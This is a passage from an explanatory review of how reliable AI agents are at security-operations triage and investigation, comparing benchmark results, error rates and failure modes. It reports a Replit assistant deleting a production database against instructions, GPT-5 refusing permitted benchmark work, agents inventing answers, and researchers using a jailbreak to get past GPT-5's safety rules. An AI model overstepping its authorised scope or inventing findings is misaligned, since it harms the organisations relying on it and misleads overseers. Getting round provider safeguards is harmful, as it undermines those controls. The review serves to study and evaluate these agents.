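# Reliability, errors and unpredictable behaviour of AI agents in cybersecurity operations

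## What do AI agents do in security operations, and what makes one reliable?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action, running a software tool and reading the result before it chooses again. Organisations are giving agents work that security analysts have done by hand, such as judging alerts, reconstructing intrusions, repairing compromised machines and finding flaws in software. Much of this work belongs to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Vendors already sell SOC products that contain agents, but *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) found little beyond marketing material on how those products operate.

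The reliability of such an agent is hard to judge because the term covers several properties. Real attacks are also so rare among alerts that an agent can be right about almost every alert and still be useless.

### One alert, from detection to repair

An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. These tools watch network traffic and individual computers, and send their output to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which the SOC uses to collect and search its logs and alerts.

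*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, traces one case at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a nine-person SOC guards a research network with more than 17,000 users. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database, and two minutes later downloaded three files to the server. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The network monitor raised about 1,100 alerts in all, 1,069 of them for attempts to log in to web servers. Analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, opened a ticket, confirmed that the download was malicious, suspended related servers and cut off access to the database. On 23 December they restored an image of the server for forensic work and shut the machine down.

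The first step for any of those alerts is triage, which means dismissing the alert or escalating it for further investigation. Junior analysts, known as tier 1, make most of these decisions. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in a university SOC, where two of them worked shifts as tier-1 analysts, and they describe the routine. The analyst checks an outside address against threat-intelligence services for a bad reputation, then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that communicated with it. The analyst uses a second system to turn that machine's network address into a hostname, and a third to find the device's owner. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small fraction of the time judging whether an alert is an intrusion or an ordinary event that triggered a rule.

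Escalated alerts go to more senior (tier 2) analysts, whose investigations follow no fixed route. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ransomware attack that leaves behind network logs and copies of a computer's memory. The analyst has to work out which addresses scanned the network, which downloaded file carried hidden code, and how the attacker avoided detection, and each answer raises more questions. In the Illinois records, analysts detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened, but the investigations took 53 days on average, and 65% of the attacks needed more than one analyst.

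Containment stops an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Remediation removes what the attacker left and closes the way in. Who does this work depends on how routine it is. In Microsoft's own corporate SOC, tier-1 analysts fix whatever a written procedure covers, typically in seconds to minutes. They pass an incident to tier 2 if no procedure fits or if the repair means isolating and cleaning a device. Only about 4% of incidents reach tier 3, which concentrates on advanced analysis and on threat hunting, the search through logs for intrusions that no alert has pointed out. Hunting matters because triage can only catch what the tools have flagged. Yang and colleagues compared 11 successful Illinois attacks with the alert logs and found that network alerts could not reveal 4 of them.

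### How an agent differs from a script

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. They usually use a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which runs a predefined series of steps, called a playbook, when a given event occurs. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies describe such platforms in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). A playbook for a suspicious connection might look up the address's reputation score and block the address if the score is worse than a set threshold. The playbook runs the same steps each time, so it repeats any mistake on every similar event, and an engineer can trace the mistake to a rule and change the rule.

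An agent has no such list of steps. It consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and limits. The harness gives the model the alert, its standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to run one of them, such as a SIEM search for a particular machine in a particular hour. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model can then request another tool, and the cycle repeats until it writes a conclusion or the agent reaches a limit on time or tool calls.

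Banstola and colleagues built an agent of this kind for tier-1 work, where each lookup depends on the result of the last. Their harness lets the agent call only a fixed set of functions, checks the format of every request before running it, and stops any run that exceeds its time limit. Analysts can edit the agent's standing instructions themselves, including the order in which it tries tools and when it drops a line of inquiry.

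Unlike earlier automated systems, an AI agent chooses what to look at next. Those systems also use context, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that they process it by a fixed procedure and do not gather more when they have too little evidence. The agent's freedom to choose also lets it search in the wrong place or stop too early, and it can investigate the same alert differently on a second run.

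### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

The damage an agent's mistake can do depends on what happens to its output. Researchers divide autonomy into levels in different ways. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses five levels, but three cover most cases.

An advising agent gathers evidence and recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built works this way. Its tools can read the SOC's systems but not change them, so the worst result of a bad run is a wasted investigation, as long as the analyst notices that the run was bad.

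Some agents prepare a response and wait for approval, while others carry it out on their own. Microsoft offers both arrangements in its Defender security software, for automated investigation in general. According to Microsoft, an investigation ends with a verdict on each piece of evidence and a set of responses, such as quarantining a file, stopping a process or isolating a device. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends full automation, in which the software carries out the responses by itself. Under semi-automation, some responses wait for approval. However, Microsoft also lets a separate function, automatic attack disruption, run without manual approval on devices set to semi-automation.

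Levels of autonomy therefore apply to individual actions, so a single agent can operate at several levels. An agent with read-only access to every system but permission to close alerts acts autonomously whenever it closes one, which is easy to overlook.

### Two kinds of error, and why rarity matters

A false negative is a real attack that the agent dismisses or fails to find. A false positive is harmless activity that it reports as an attack. Recall is the share of real attacks that it catches, and precision is the share of its reported attacks that are real. The base rate is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks.

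Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks, a base rate of 0.2%. One agent catches 95% of the attacks and correctly dismisses 90% of the harmless alerts, while a second agent dismisses every alert. The 95% is generous, since each of the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed at least 40%.

| | First agent | Agent that dismisses everything |
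|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 19 | 0 |
| Real attacks dismissed | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 998 | 0 |
| Harmless alerts dismissed | 8,982 | 9,980 |
| Recall | 95% | 0% |
| Precision | 1.9% | undefined (no escalations) |
| Accuracy (all correct decisions) | 90% | 99.8% |

On accuracy the useless agent wins by almost ten points, because harmless alerts make up nearly the whole count. The first agent's precision looks dismal for the same reason: one tenth of 9,980 is a much larger number than 95% of 20. In general,

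precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that the agent escalates, here 10%. For half of this agent's escalations to be real, it would have to dismiss 99.8% of the harmless alerts correctly.

The formula also shows how much an agent's precision depends on the share of alerts linked to attacks. Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day in Illinois and tied 0.01% of them to successful attacks. At that base rate, the first agent's precision falls to about 0.1%, or one real attack in roughly 1,050 escalations. In the test set that Tsegai and colleagues used, 18% of the alerts are attack-related, and the same agent's precision would be about 68%.

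The base rate also depends on what counts as a real attack. At least 27% of the Illinois alerts came from failed attempts. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule matched correctly but the activity had an accepted explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps for an old system. The base rate is more than a quarter if a SOC counts failed attempts, but one in ten thousand if it counts only successful break-ins. Benign triggers are also why triage needs local knowledge, since the alert doesn't show that somebody has approved the old software.

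### What each error costs

If an analyst spent ten minutes on each false positive (an assumption, for scale), the 998 harmless escalations would take 166 hours a day, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, and the Illinois SOC has nine people. The Australian guidance warns that teams facing many false positives may also develop alert fatigue and miss real incidents or respond late. People also seem to judge alarms less accurately when they are used to few of them being real. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an experiment by Dutt and colleagues that trained one group on alarms that were real 52% of the time and another on alarms that were real 12% of the time. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, and the first group caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. An agent that escalates too much can therefore lead analysts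 to miss real attacks.

The harm from a false negative ranges from nothing to the theft of the organisation's data. An alert is worth escalating when the probability that it is real, multiplied by the cost of missing an attack, exceeds the cost of a check. If a missed attack costs 10,000 times as much as a check, the threshold is a probability of 0.01%. With a base rate of 0.2%, dismissing an alert makes sense only if it is at least twenty times less likely than average to be real. By this standard, a precision of 1.9% is acceptable, and the main constraint is how many checks the team can carry out.

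A wrong escalation is also more likely to be corrected than a wrong dismissal. A person sees the escalated alert and can correct the mistake, but Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may receive no further review. The SOC learns its agent's precision by working through the escalations, but it has no comparable way to learn the recall. In the example, one attack lies among 8,983 dismissed alerts, and an analyst who rechecks a random hundred of them each day has about a 1% chance of finding that day's miss. If the agent's recall fell by half, the only visible change would be fewer escalations, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement. Dismissal is therefore the riskier decision to leave unsupervised, even though it looks less drastic.

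An agent that misses one alert may still catch the intrusion, because one intrusion often sets off many alerts, as it did in Illinois. This helps less if the misses are not independent, and they probably are not. An agent that dismisses the first of 1,069 near-identical alerts is likely to dismiss the rest for the same reason.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

All the figures above measure whether an agent is right on average. That is the most common meaning of reliability, and most tests report only that.

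A second meaning of reliability is that the agent does the same thing on every run. Suppose two agents each catch 95% of attacks. One always misses the same kind, so testers can find the gap and send those alerts to a person. The other misses a different 5% each time, so sorting alerts by type won't isolate the attacks it misses. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task five times. If p is the share of successful runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, and one that it solves four times out of five scores 0.36. A task that it always fails also scores 1, so even an agent that dismisses every alert gets a perfect score, and the measure means little without accuracy beside it.

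Reliability also depends on how much harm an agent does when it is wrong. If it cuts a laptop off the network by mistake, an administrator can undo that in a minute, but doing the same to a hospital's records server is a serious incident. Rabanser and colleagues base their safety score on the probability that an agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of the violations. They keep this score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise look fine.

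Last, an agent may act outside its authorised scope, which is the set of systems and actions the organisation has permitted. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. An agent can also leave its scope and still get the right answer. For example, it could correctly confirm an intrusion by logging in to a supplier's server with a password it found in the logs, but that would be unauthorised access to another company's computer.

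An agent can improve on one of these properties without improving on the others. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but their overall reliability score rose only a little. That score combines consistency, robustness to small changes in conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The newest models did break fewer rules, however. Neither test involves security work, so the gains in a SOC may be larger or smaller. Their argument about autonomy still applies there. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to somebody who checks its work, but is unacceptable where nobody does.

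## How often do agents dismiss real attacks?

Across the published tests, agents dismiss from about 2% to 70% of real attacks. The rate depends on the model, but a more capable model does not always catch more attacks. The rate also depends heavily on whether the agent has to find the evidence itself, and on what it does when it finds none.

### A test in which the agent must search

Tsegai and colleagues measured the highest miss rates, using their own benchmark, ALERT-BENCH. They built it from four days of logs recorded on a company network under a staged attack, in which the attacker mostly probed a web server for hidden pages and for flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites. They replayed the logs through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. A record of the attacker's actions links 225 of these to the attack. The other 1,022 are harmless and come mostly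 from ordinary mail-server logins and encrypted connections.

The agent starts with only one alert. It can look up related alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or a user name, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and match machine identifiers to machines. It chooses what to look for and when to stop, then escalates or dismisses the alert. This is close to what a tier-1 analyst does.

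Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had the same tools.

| Design | How it works | Attacks caught (of 225) | Share missed | False escalations (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls, then decides | 134 | 40.4% | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five calls, choosing each after reading the last result | 109 | 51.6% | 15 |
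| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 103 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 110 | 51.1% | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 67 | 70.2% | 69 |

(Some of these counts are not in the paper but follow from its published rates.)

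The simplest design, Direct-Prompt, did best, and more computation did not help. Direct-Prompt used about 5,100 tokens per alert (tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure a model's work). Self-Consistency used 28,000 and missed 31 more attacks than Direct-Prompt, while Chain-of-Verification used 33,400 and missed 67 more. The limits on tool calls don't explain this, since every design used fewer calls on average than it was allowed.

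The errors are also lopsided. Direct-Prompt dismissed 91 attacks and escalated one harmless alert, so an analyst who saw only its escalations would find just one error.

### Where the investigations went wrong

Tsegai and colleagues analysed all 6,235 transcripts, one for each design on each alert. Both ReAct and Direct-Prompt dismissed attack alerts much more often when none of their searches returned a record. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of these alerts, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned a record. The figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%.

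ReAct missed 69 of 70 attacks when it found no records and 47 of 155 when it found some. Direct-Prompt missed 44 of 55 when it found no records and 47 of 170 when it found some. Both designs missed 47 attacks after finding records, so all of ReAct's 25 additional misses came from investigations that found none.

An empty result shows only that one search matched no records. An attacker looking for hidden pages uses a program to request a long list of guessed URLs, each perhaps only once. If the agent searches for the requested URL, it finds only the alert it started with, whereas a search for the attacker's IP address would probably find the rest of the scan. Tsegai and colleagues saw this mistake when they tested AIDA, their own design, on a second recorded attack.

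The five designs together dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 937 (82%) of those dismissals were correct. Harmless alerts also made up 82% of the test set, so dismissing alerts at random would have been just as accurate. In a SOC where only 0.2% of alerts are real attacks, the same practice would be right almost every time, so people would have little reason to question it.

Agents became less likely to escalate an attack alert as more of their searches came back empty. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. Self-Refine escalated 84.2% with no empty searches, 49.1% after two, and 18.6% after three or more. A longer investigation can therefore make an agent more confident in a wrong dismissal.

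It is less clear that the empty searches cause the dismissals. An attack that leaves few traces is harder to judge and also produces more empty searches, so the difficulty of the alert could explain both. Tsegai and colleagues use the harmless alerts as a control. For those alerts, the dismissal rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether the agent found records. But the agents dismissed nearly all harmless alerts anyway, so that rate had little room to rise. Empty searches also can't explain all the misses, because in 391 of the 602 the agent had records and still dismissed the attack.

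Self-review made the agents' decisions less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors but introducing 79 new ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records, so it was only reinterpreting what it had already read.

Most of the errors Self-Refine introduced were false escalations of harmless alerts, which rose from 8 to 65. These take up analysts' time but do little other harm. In Chain-of-Verification, the review reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67 and also added false escalations.

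The agents did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert may get no further review. The number of tool calls before the two decisions differed by at most 25% in any design, and in four of the five designs the agent had found less when it dismissed. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Part of this difference reflects the empty-search pattern, in which agents that find nothing tend to dismiss. But none of the five designs checks whether the agent has looked at enough before it closes an alert.

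The same model and tools could catch most of the missed attacks. For 199 of the 225 attacks, at least one of the five designs escalated the alert, and all five missed the other 26. Identical harmless activity can't explain many of the misses, because only three attack alerts have a log line that also appears word for word in harmless traffic. Each design judged each alert only once, though, so some of the disagreement between designs may be chance variation between runs.

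### Narrow attacks and an older model

ALERT-BENCH covers very few kinds of attack. Of its 225 attack alerts, 220 come from searches for hidden web pages and scans for WordPress flaws. Three more come from scans for network services, and two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. The results therefore give almost no evidence of how agents handle stolen passwords, malicious files or data theft. Tsegai and colleagues used one recorded attack for the comparison, and chose it because it had the fewest alerts of the eight available.

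The narrowness also makes the agents look worse compared with a simple script. Two rules, both triggered by web server error pages, produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would catch 97.8% of the attacks with no false escalations. It would work much less well on a live web server, where broken links and faulty programs cause the same errors. Even so, an agent that misses 40% of such alerts adds little to the rules that raised them.

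Some misses may not be mistakes. A scan that gets only error pages is a failed attempt, and a SOC that counts only successful break-ins as real attacks might close the alert on purpose. An agent needs to be told which policy applies.

Instructions seem to matter a great deal. AIDA divides the work among several agents, and the investigating agent is told that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation, and that the alert itself may be the only evidence of a scan. Working alone, with the same model and tools, this agent caught 92.6% of the attacks in a 300-alert subset. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted its instructions on other alerts from the same recording, so the figure may overstate its performance. The result still suggests that GPT-4.1 could recognise most of these attacks, and that the five common designs gave it too little reason to escalate them.

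GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but two studies of models from 2026 suggest that newer models still lean towards dismissal. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Google's Gemini 4 in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Other software first combined weak signals into alerts, which covered 39 of the 73 simulated attacks. Gemini 4 then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and machines involved.

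Gemini 4 cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 to 3.3 a day. But it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, which left 12 of the 39 attacks with no open alert. When Canale gave the model tools to investigate with, it closed 18 of 46 such alerts, left 9 of the 39 attacks with no open alert, and let through 9.3 false alarms a day. The model made these mistakes by judging real evidence of an attack to be harmless, not by inventing evidence. Every event it cited was in the alert's records.

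Canale worked alone, on a simulation he built, and set Gemini 4 to low reasoning effort. Higher effort might have improved the results. On the other hand, the simulation records every event and links every identity, which few real networks do.

The other study, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), uses real cases from a large SOC whose analysts had labelled suspicious activity on Windows computers as malicious or benign. The researchers, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, tested several general-purpose models on 1,000 cases. The models had no tools and were given only a record of each case, with details such as which program had started which other program, how common it was, and any notes from related cases.

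Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 97.2% of the benign cases but only 47.0% of the malicious ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 50.9% of the malicious cases, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 31.4%. The published rates imply that about 61% of the cases were malicious, so a scarcity of attacks in the sample does not explain the dismissals. Opus labelled about 70% of the cases benign. This may reflect a general expectation that most alerts are harmless, which is true in most SOCs but not in this sample.

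Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a much smaller model, did not lean this way. It caught 67.2% of the malicious cases and recognised 63.7% of the benign ones. CrowdStrike has an interest in the comparison, because Khanna and colleagues use it to argue for a specialised system they trained on the company's own data. The models also could not look anything up, so their scores measure initial judgement more than investigation.

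### An agent that caught 97% of attacks

The errors go in the opposite direction in a test from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built the test, *SIR-Bench*, from 129 patterns in the company's records of past security incidents. They recreated each pattern in a dedicated cloud account, carried out the attack from a separate account, and used a language model to generate variations, which security engineers reviewed. The test contains 794 cases, made up of 475 attacks and 319 false alarms.

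Over ten runs, the AWS agent caught an average of 97.1% of the attacks and rejected an average of 73.4% of the false alarms. The 475 attacks include break-ins by password guessing, unauthorised access, misconfigured systems and malicious files, so they cover much more of a SOC's concerns than the web scans in ALERT-BENCH do.

An agent can reach the correct verdict without investigating. Begimher and colleagues call it alert parroting when an agent restates the alert without finding new evidence. Suppose an alert reports that someone has used a server's credentials from an outside address. A parroting agent escalates it and explains that the credentials appear to be stolen, which the analyst already knew. An agent that investigates would find out which other accounts and files the intruder accessed and where the data went. Both agents get the same triage score, but only the one that investigates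 saves the analyst any work.

To test whether the agent was investigating or just repeating the alert, engineers listed the findings that a thorough investigation of each case should produce. They marked as new those that were not in the alert and could only come from using a tool. A program compared the agent's report with the list and counted a match when enough of the wording overlapped. It agreed with human reviewers on 91.3% of findings. By this measure, the AWS agent did more than repeat the alert, but it reported only 41.9% of the expected new findings in the attack cases, an average of 5.67 per case.

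On malicious files, the agent escalated 52 of the 54 attacks (96.3%) but discovered only 18.0% of the new findings. It could search a log of requests to AWS services, but that log does not record which programs run inside a machine. The shortage of evidence made the agent escalate, and it also escalated 38 of the 73 false alarms. The GPT-4.1 agents in ALERT-BENCH, by contrast, dismissed the alert when their searches came back empty.

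Some of the published figures don't agree with each other. Begimher and colleagues give the share of false alarms rejected in each category of attack:

| Category | False alarms | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing (brute force) | 59 | 61.0% |
| Unauthorised access | 112 | 76.8% |
| Misconfiguration | 75 | 82.7% |
| Malicious file execution | 73 | 47.8% |

Weighted by the number of cases, these average 68.6%, not 73.4%. At that rate, the agent would have raised about 100 false alarms instead of the reported 85. For new findings, the category averages give 33.9% overall, well below the reported 41.9%. The share of cases with at least five new findings (68.4%) is also higher than the share with at least three (64.6%), which is impossible.

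The combined score also needs a correction. Begimher and colleagues merge the detection rate D and the rejection rate R into an F-score with a weight β of 3, so that detection counts for more. They print the formula as

F = (1 + β²) × D × R ÷ (β² × D + R).

With D = 0.971 and R = 0.734, the printed formula gives 0.75, but the paper reports 0.942. Swapping D and R in the denominator gives 0.94, so the reported score seems to come from the usual version of the formula. The misprint does not affect the detection rate.

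A more important limitation is that the developers tested their own agent on their own benchmark. They didn't name the model it uses or test any other agent for comparison. They compare its results with those of human analysts, who they say typically catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They attribute these figures to "SOC operational data" without citing a published study, and they don't report giving the 794 cases to any analysts. The claim that the agent detects more attacks than people do is therefore unproven.

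At its published rates, the AWS agent would catch 19 of the 20 real attacks in a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day. It would also escalate about 2,655 false alarms, or about 3,130 if the category figures are correct. Fewer than 1% of the escalations would be real. Checking 2,655 false alarms at ten minutes each would take 442 hours a day, or 55 eight-hour shifts.

This is probably too pessimistic, since the engineers designed the false alarms in SIR-Bench to resemble attacks. On an ordinary day, many alerts come from routine events that are easier to dismiss.

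### When the agent already has the evidence

Jajodia and colleagues report the best results, on the triage part of SIABENCH, a benchmark that also contains deeper investigations. Of the 135 triage scenarios, 55 are attacks and 80 are false alarms. The agent receives an alert from a network monitor and a recording of about 10,000 packets of the relevant traffic. It can analyse the recording with standard tools, and has to decide whether the alert is a real attack or a false alarm.

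| Model | Attacks caught (of 55) | False alarms rejected (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

The choice of model makes a large difference, mostly to how often it mistakes false alarms for attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught 85% of the attacks but mistook 34 of the 80 false alarms for attacks. GPT-5 made no such mistake, but its true error rate on false alarms could still be a few percent. A model with a 3.7% error rate would have a 5% chance of getting through 80 false alarms without a mistake, and on a day of 10,000 alerts it would wrongly escalate about 370.

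The provider's safety rules stopped GPT-5 from doing some of the work, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round such rules, to make it complete every scenario in their benchmark. A SOC that used GPT-5 without a jailbreak might have received refusals instead of verdicts.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Model | What the model has to work with | Attack alerts escalated | Harmless alerts dismissed |
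|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, best design | One alert and a searchable SIEM | 59.6% | 99.9% |
| Canale | Gemini 4, without tools | An alert, up to 25 events and background | 64% | 90% |
| Khanna and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | One record of suspicious activity | 47.0% | 97.2% |
| Begimher and colleagues | Not named | An alert and searchable cloud logs | 97.1% | 73.4% |
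| Jajodia and colleagues | GPT-5 | An alert and a recording of the traffic | 94.5% | 100% |

Model age explains little of the variation in how often agents dismiss real attacks. GPT-4o-mini caught a larger share of attacks in SIABENCH than the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 did on CrowdStrike's cases.

How an agent gets its evidence explains more. SIABENCH gives the agent the right recording, so it can't search in the wrong place. Many of the attacks, such as password guessing and flooding a server with traffic, are also easy to see in the traffic. Most of the false alarms come with recordings that contain no attack, so an agent can often reach the right answer by checking whether anything bad happened, without deciding whether the alert is part of it. In a SOC, an agent usually has to separate the attack from other network activity at the time. But CrowdStrike's test also gave the Claude models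 their evidence, and they still missed about half the malicious cases or more, so having the right record isn't enough if it is ambiguous.

The remaining difference is how readily the agents escalate. The GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude models in the top three rows dismiss nearly all false alarms but also many real attacks, while the AWS agent catches nearly every attack but escalates a quarter of the false alarms. The agents may be similarly skilled and have different thresholds for escalating, but they were tested on cases too different to tell. An organisation can probably move the threshold by changing the agent's instructions, judging by the high recall of AIDA's investigating agent. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack would do.

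On the same day of 10,000 alerts, Direct-Prompt would catch about 12 attacks and make about 10 false escalations, while the AWS agent would catch 19 attacks and make 2,655 false escalations. The figure of 10 is a rough estimate because it is based on a single error in the test. If a missed attack is as bad as 10,000 checks, the AWS agent does far better overall, provided that the SOC has enough people to do the checking. The two perform equally well if a missed attack is as bad as about 350 checks, or 59 hours of an analyst's time.

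## Can agents reconstruct an attack, or find one that raised no alert?

Agents can reconstruct most of an attack when someone has already worked out which questions to ask. The best models answer more than 90% of such questions correctly. In a test where agents had to search logs without being given questions, the best model flagged fewer than 5% of the malicious events. The two figures come from different models and measure different things, so the gap between them overstates how much guidance helps, but scores do fall as agents get less guidance.

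### Answering questions about a known attack

Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM, published the logs and questions from a training competition called Boss of the SOC (BOTS) in 2017. The first version covers two attacks on a fictional company, a website defacement and a ransomware infection. Players search the logs to answer 31 questions that lead them through the attacks. A wrong answer reveals a hint, and a correct answer after a hint earns fewer points.

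In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave AI agents the same 31 questions. The agents could search the logs in Splunk, run their own code and make a few lookups on outside services. Each model attempted every question three times, making 93 attempts per model.

| Model | Share of points | Correct answers | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 96.8% | 6 |
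| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 95.7% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 97.8% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 95.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 90.3% | 16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 77.8% | 84.9% | 36 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | 82.8% | 48 |

Models that searched more did not do better. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with about six tool calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 48 and scored 21 points lower. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that the extra searches often come after the agent has overlooked the field or step that matters. An agent that is stuck will make more calls, so capping them would not necessarily improve a weak model.

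DeepSeek v4 Flash's score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9% when its spending limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt. This is weak evidence that larger budgets don't help, because the lower limit hardly constrained the agent. Under that limit, it spent an average of 47 cents per attempt, and no attempt that earned points cost more than 80 cents. Some models do need to spend more. GPT-5.5 would have scored 74.1% instead of 81.0% if its attempts had stopped at 80 cents.

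The BOTS questions reveal much of what an investigator would normally have to find out. A question about which file the attacker uploaded, for example, would reveal that there was an upload. For 23 of the 31 questions, Kassianik and colleagues also supplied the official answers to earlier questions, so an earlier mistake could not cause later ones. The hints showed the agent when its answer was wrong, and a live investigation provides no such feedback. The models may also have answered partly from memory, since Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points without seeing the logs, and the GPT-5.6 models each scored at least 12 points lower in a later run.

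Scores are lower on ExCyTIn-Bench, a similar test by Wu, Velazco and colleagues in which agents query logs from Microsoft's services to answer questions about an incident. The best agent in the 2026 version of their paper scored 0.606 out of 1.

### Getting a whole case right

SIABENCH, the benchmark whose triage results were among the best in the previous section, also contains 25 deeper investigations with 229 questions in total. Jajodia and colleagues adapted these from training exercises for junior analysts. The agent uses a Linux command line to run forensic tools on network recordings, copies of a computer's memory, malicious files and phishing emails.

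Jajodia and colleagues reworded the questions to reveal less. In the original exercise, the agent might have to identify which address carried out a port scan, meaning a search for network services that accept connections. In the new version, it has to say whether there is any evidence of a scan and, if so, which address was responsible. The agent still learns what kind of activity to look for, and because every case is a real attack, an agent that assumes the answer is yes will rarely be wrong.

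Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions per case, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 cases. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and got every question right in 5 cases.

Most of this gap arises because a case has about nine questions on average, and the agent has to get all of them right. If Claude had an independent 82% chance on each question, it would fully solve about 4 cases. It solved twice as many, so its mistakes cluster in certain cases. Some cases are harder for it. Claude answered all ten questions on one difficult network case, but only five of the fifteen on a difficult memory case. One mistake can also cause others. For instance, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a network recording can't answer any later question about what the PDF does.

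In 17 of the 25 cases, Claude's account of the attack had at least one error or gap. Requiring a fully correct case is a strict standard, because an account with one small gap can still be useful. But the average over questions is too lenient for a SOC that wants to act on the result, because the SOC can't tell from an average which accounts have errors or gaps.

Accuracy also varies with the type of finding. Claude identified every instance of reconnaissance, such as port scans, which leave an obvious pattern in network traffic. It scored 71% on questions about how the attacker got in and 64% on those about stolen passwords and other credentials. GPT-5 scored 67% and 86%, respectively. Each category has about two dozen questions or fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results still matter because a SOC has to close the way in and change the right passwords to shut the attacker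 out.

### How investigations fail

Jajodia and colleagues sorted the failed questions into three groups. The agent gave a wrong answer, used up its allotted turns, or gave up.

| Model | Questions failed | Wrong answer | Ran out of turns | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 19.3% | 14.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.0% | 23.6% | 0% | 7.4% |
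| GPT-4o | 45.4% | 19.2% | 0.4% | 25.8% |
| o3-mini | 59.4% | 58.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3% | 23.1% | 62.9% | 8.3% |

They traced these failures to five causes:

- **Wrong commands:** the agent uses the wrong syntax or settings for a tool, and the resulting error stops the investigation.
- **Loops:** the agent repeats the same command, or nearly the same one, without getting any further.
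- **Shallow investigation:** the agent settles for an obvious clue. Asked who scanned the network, weaker models picked the address that had sent the most packets, while stronger ones looked for an address that had tried many different ports.
- **Invented answers:** the agent makes up a result with no evidence behind it.
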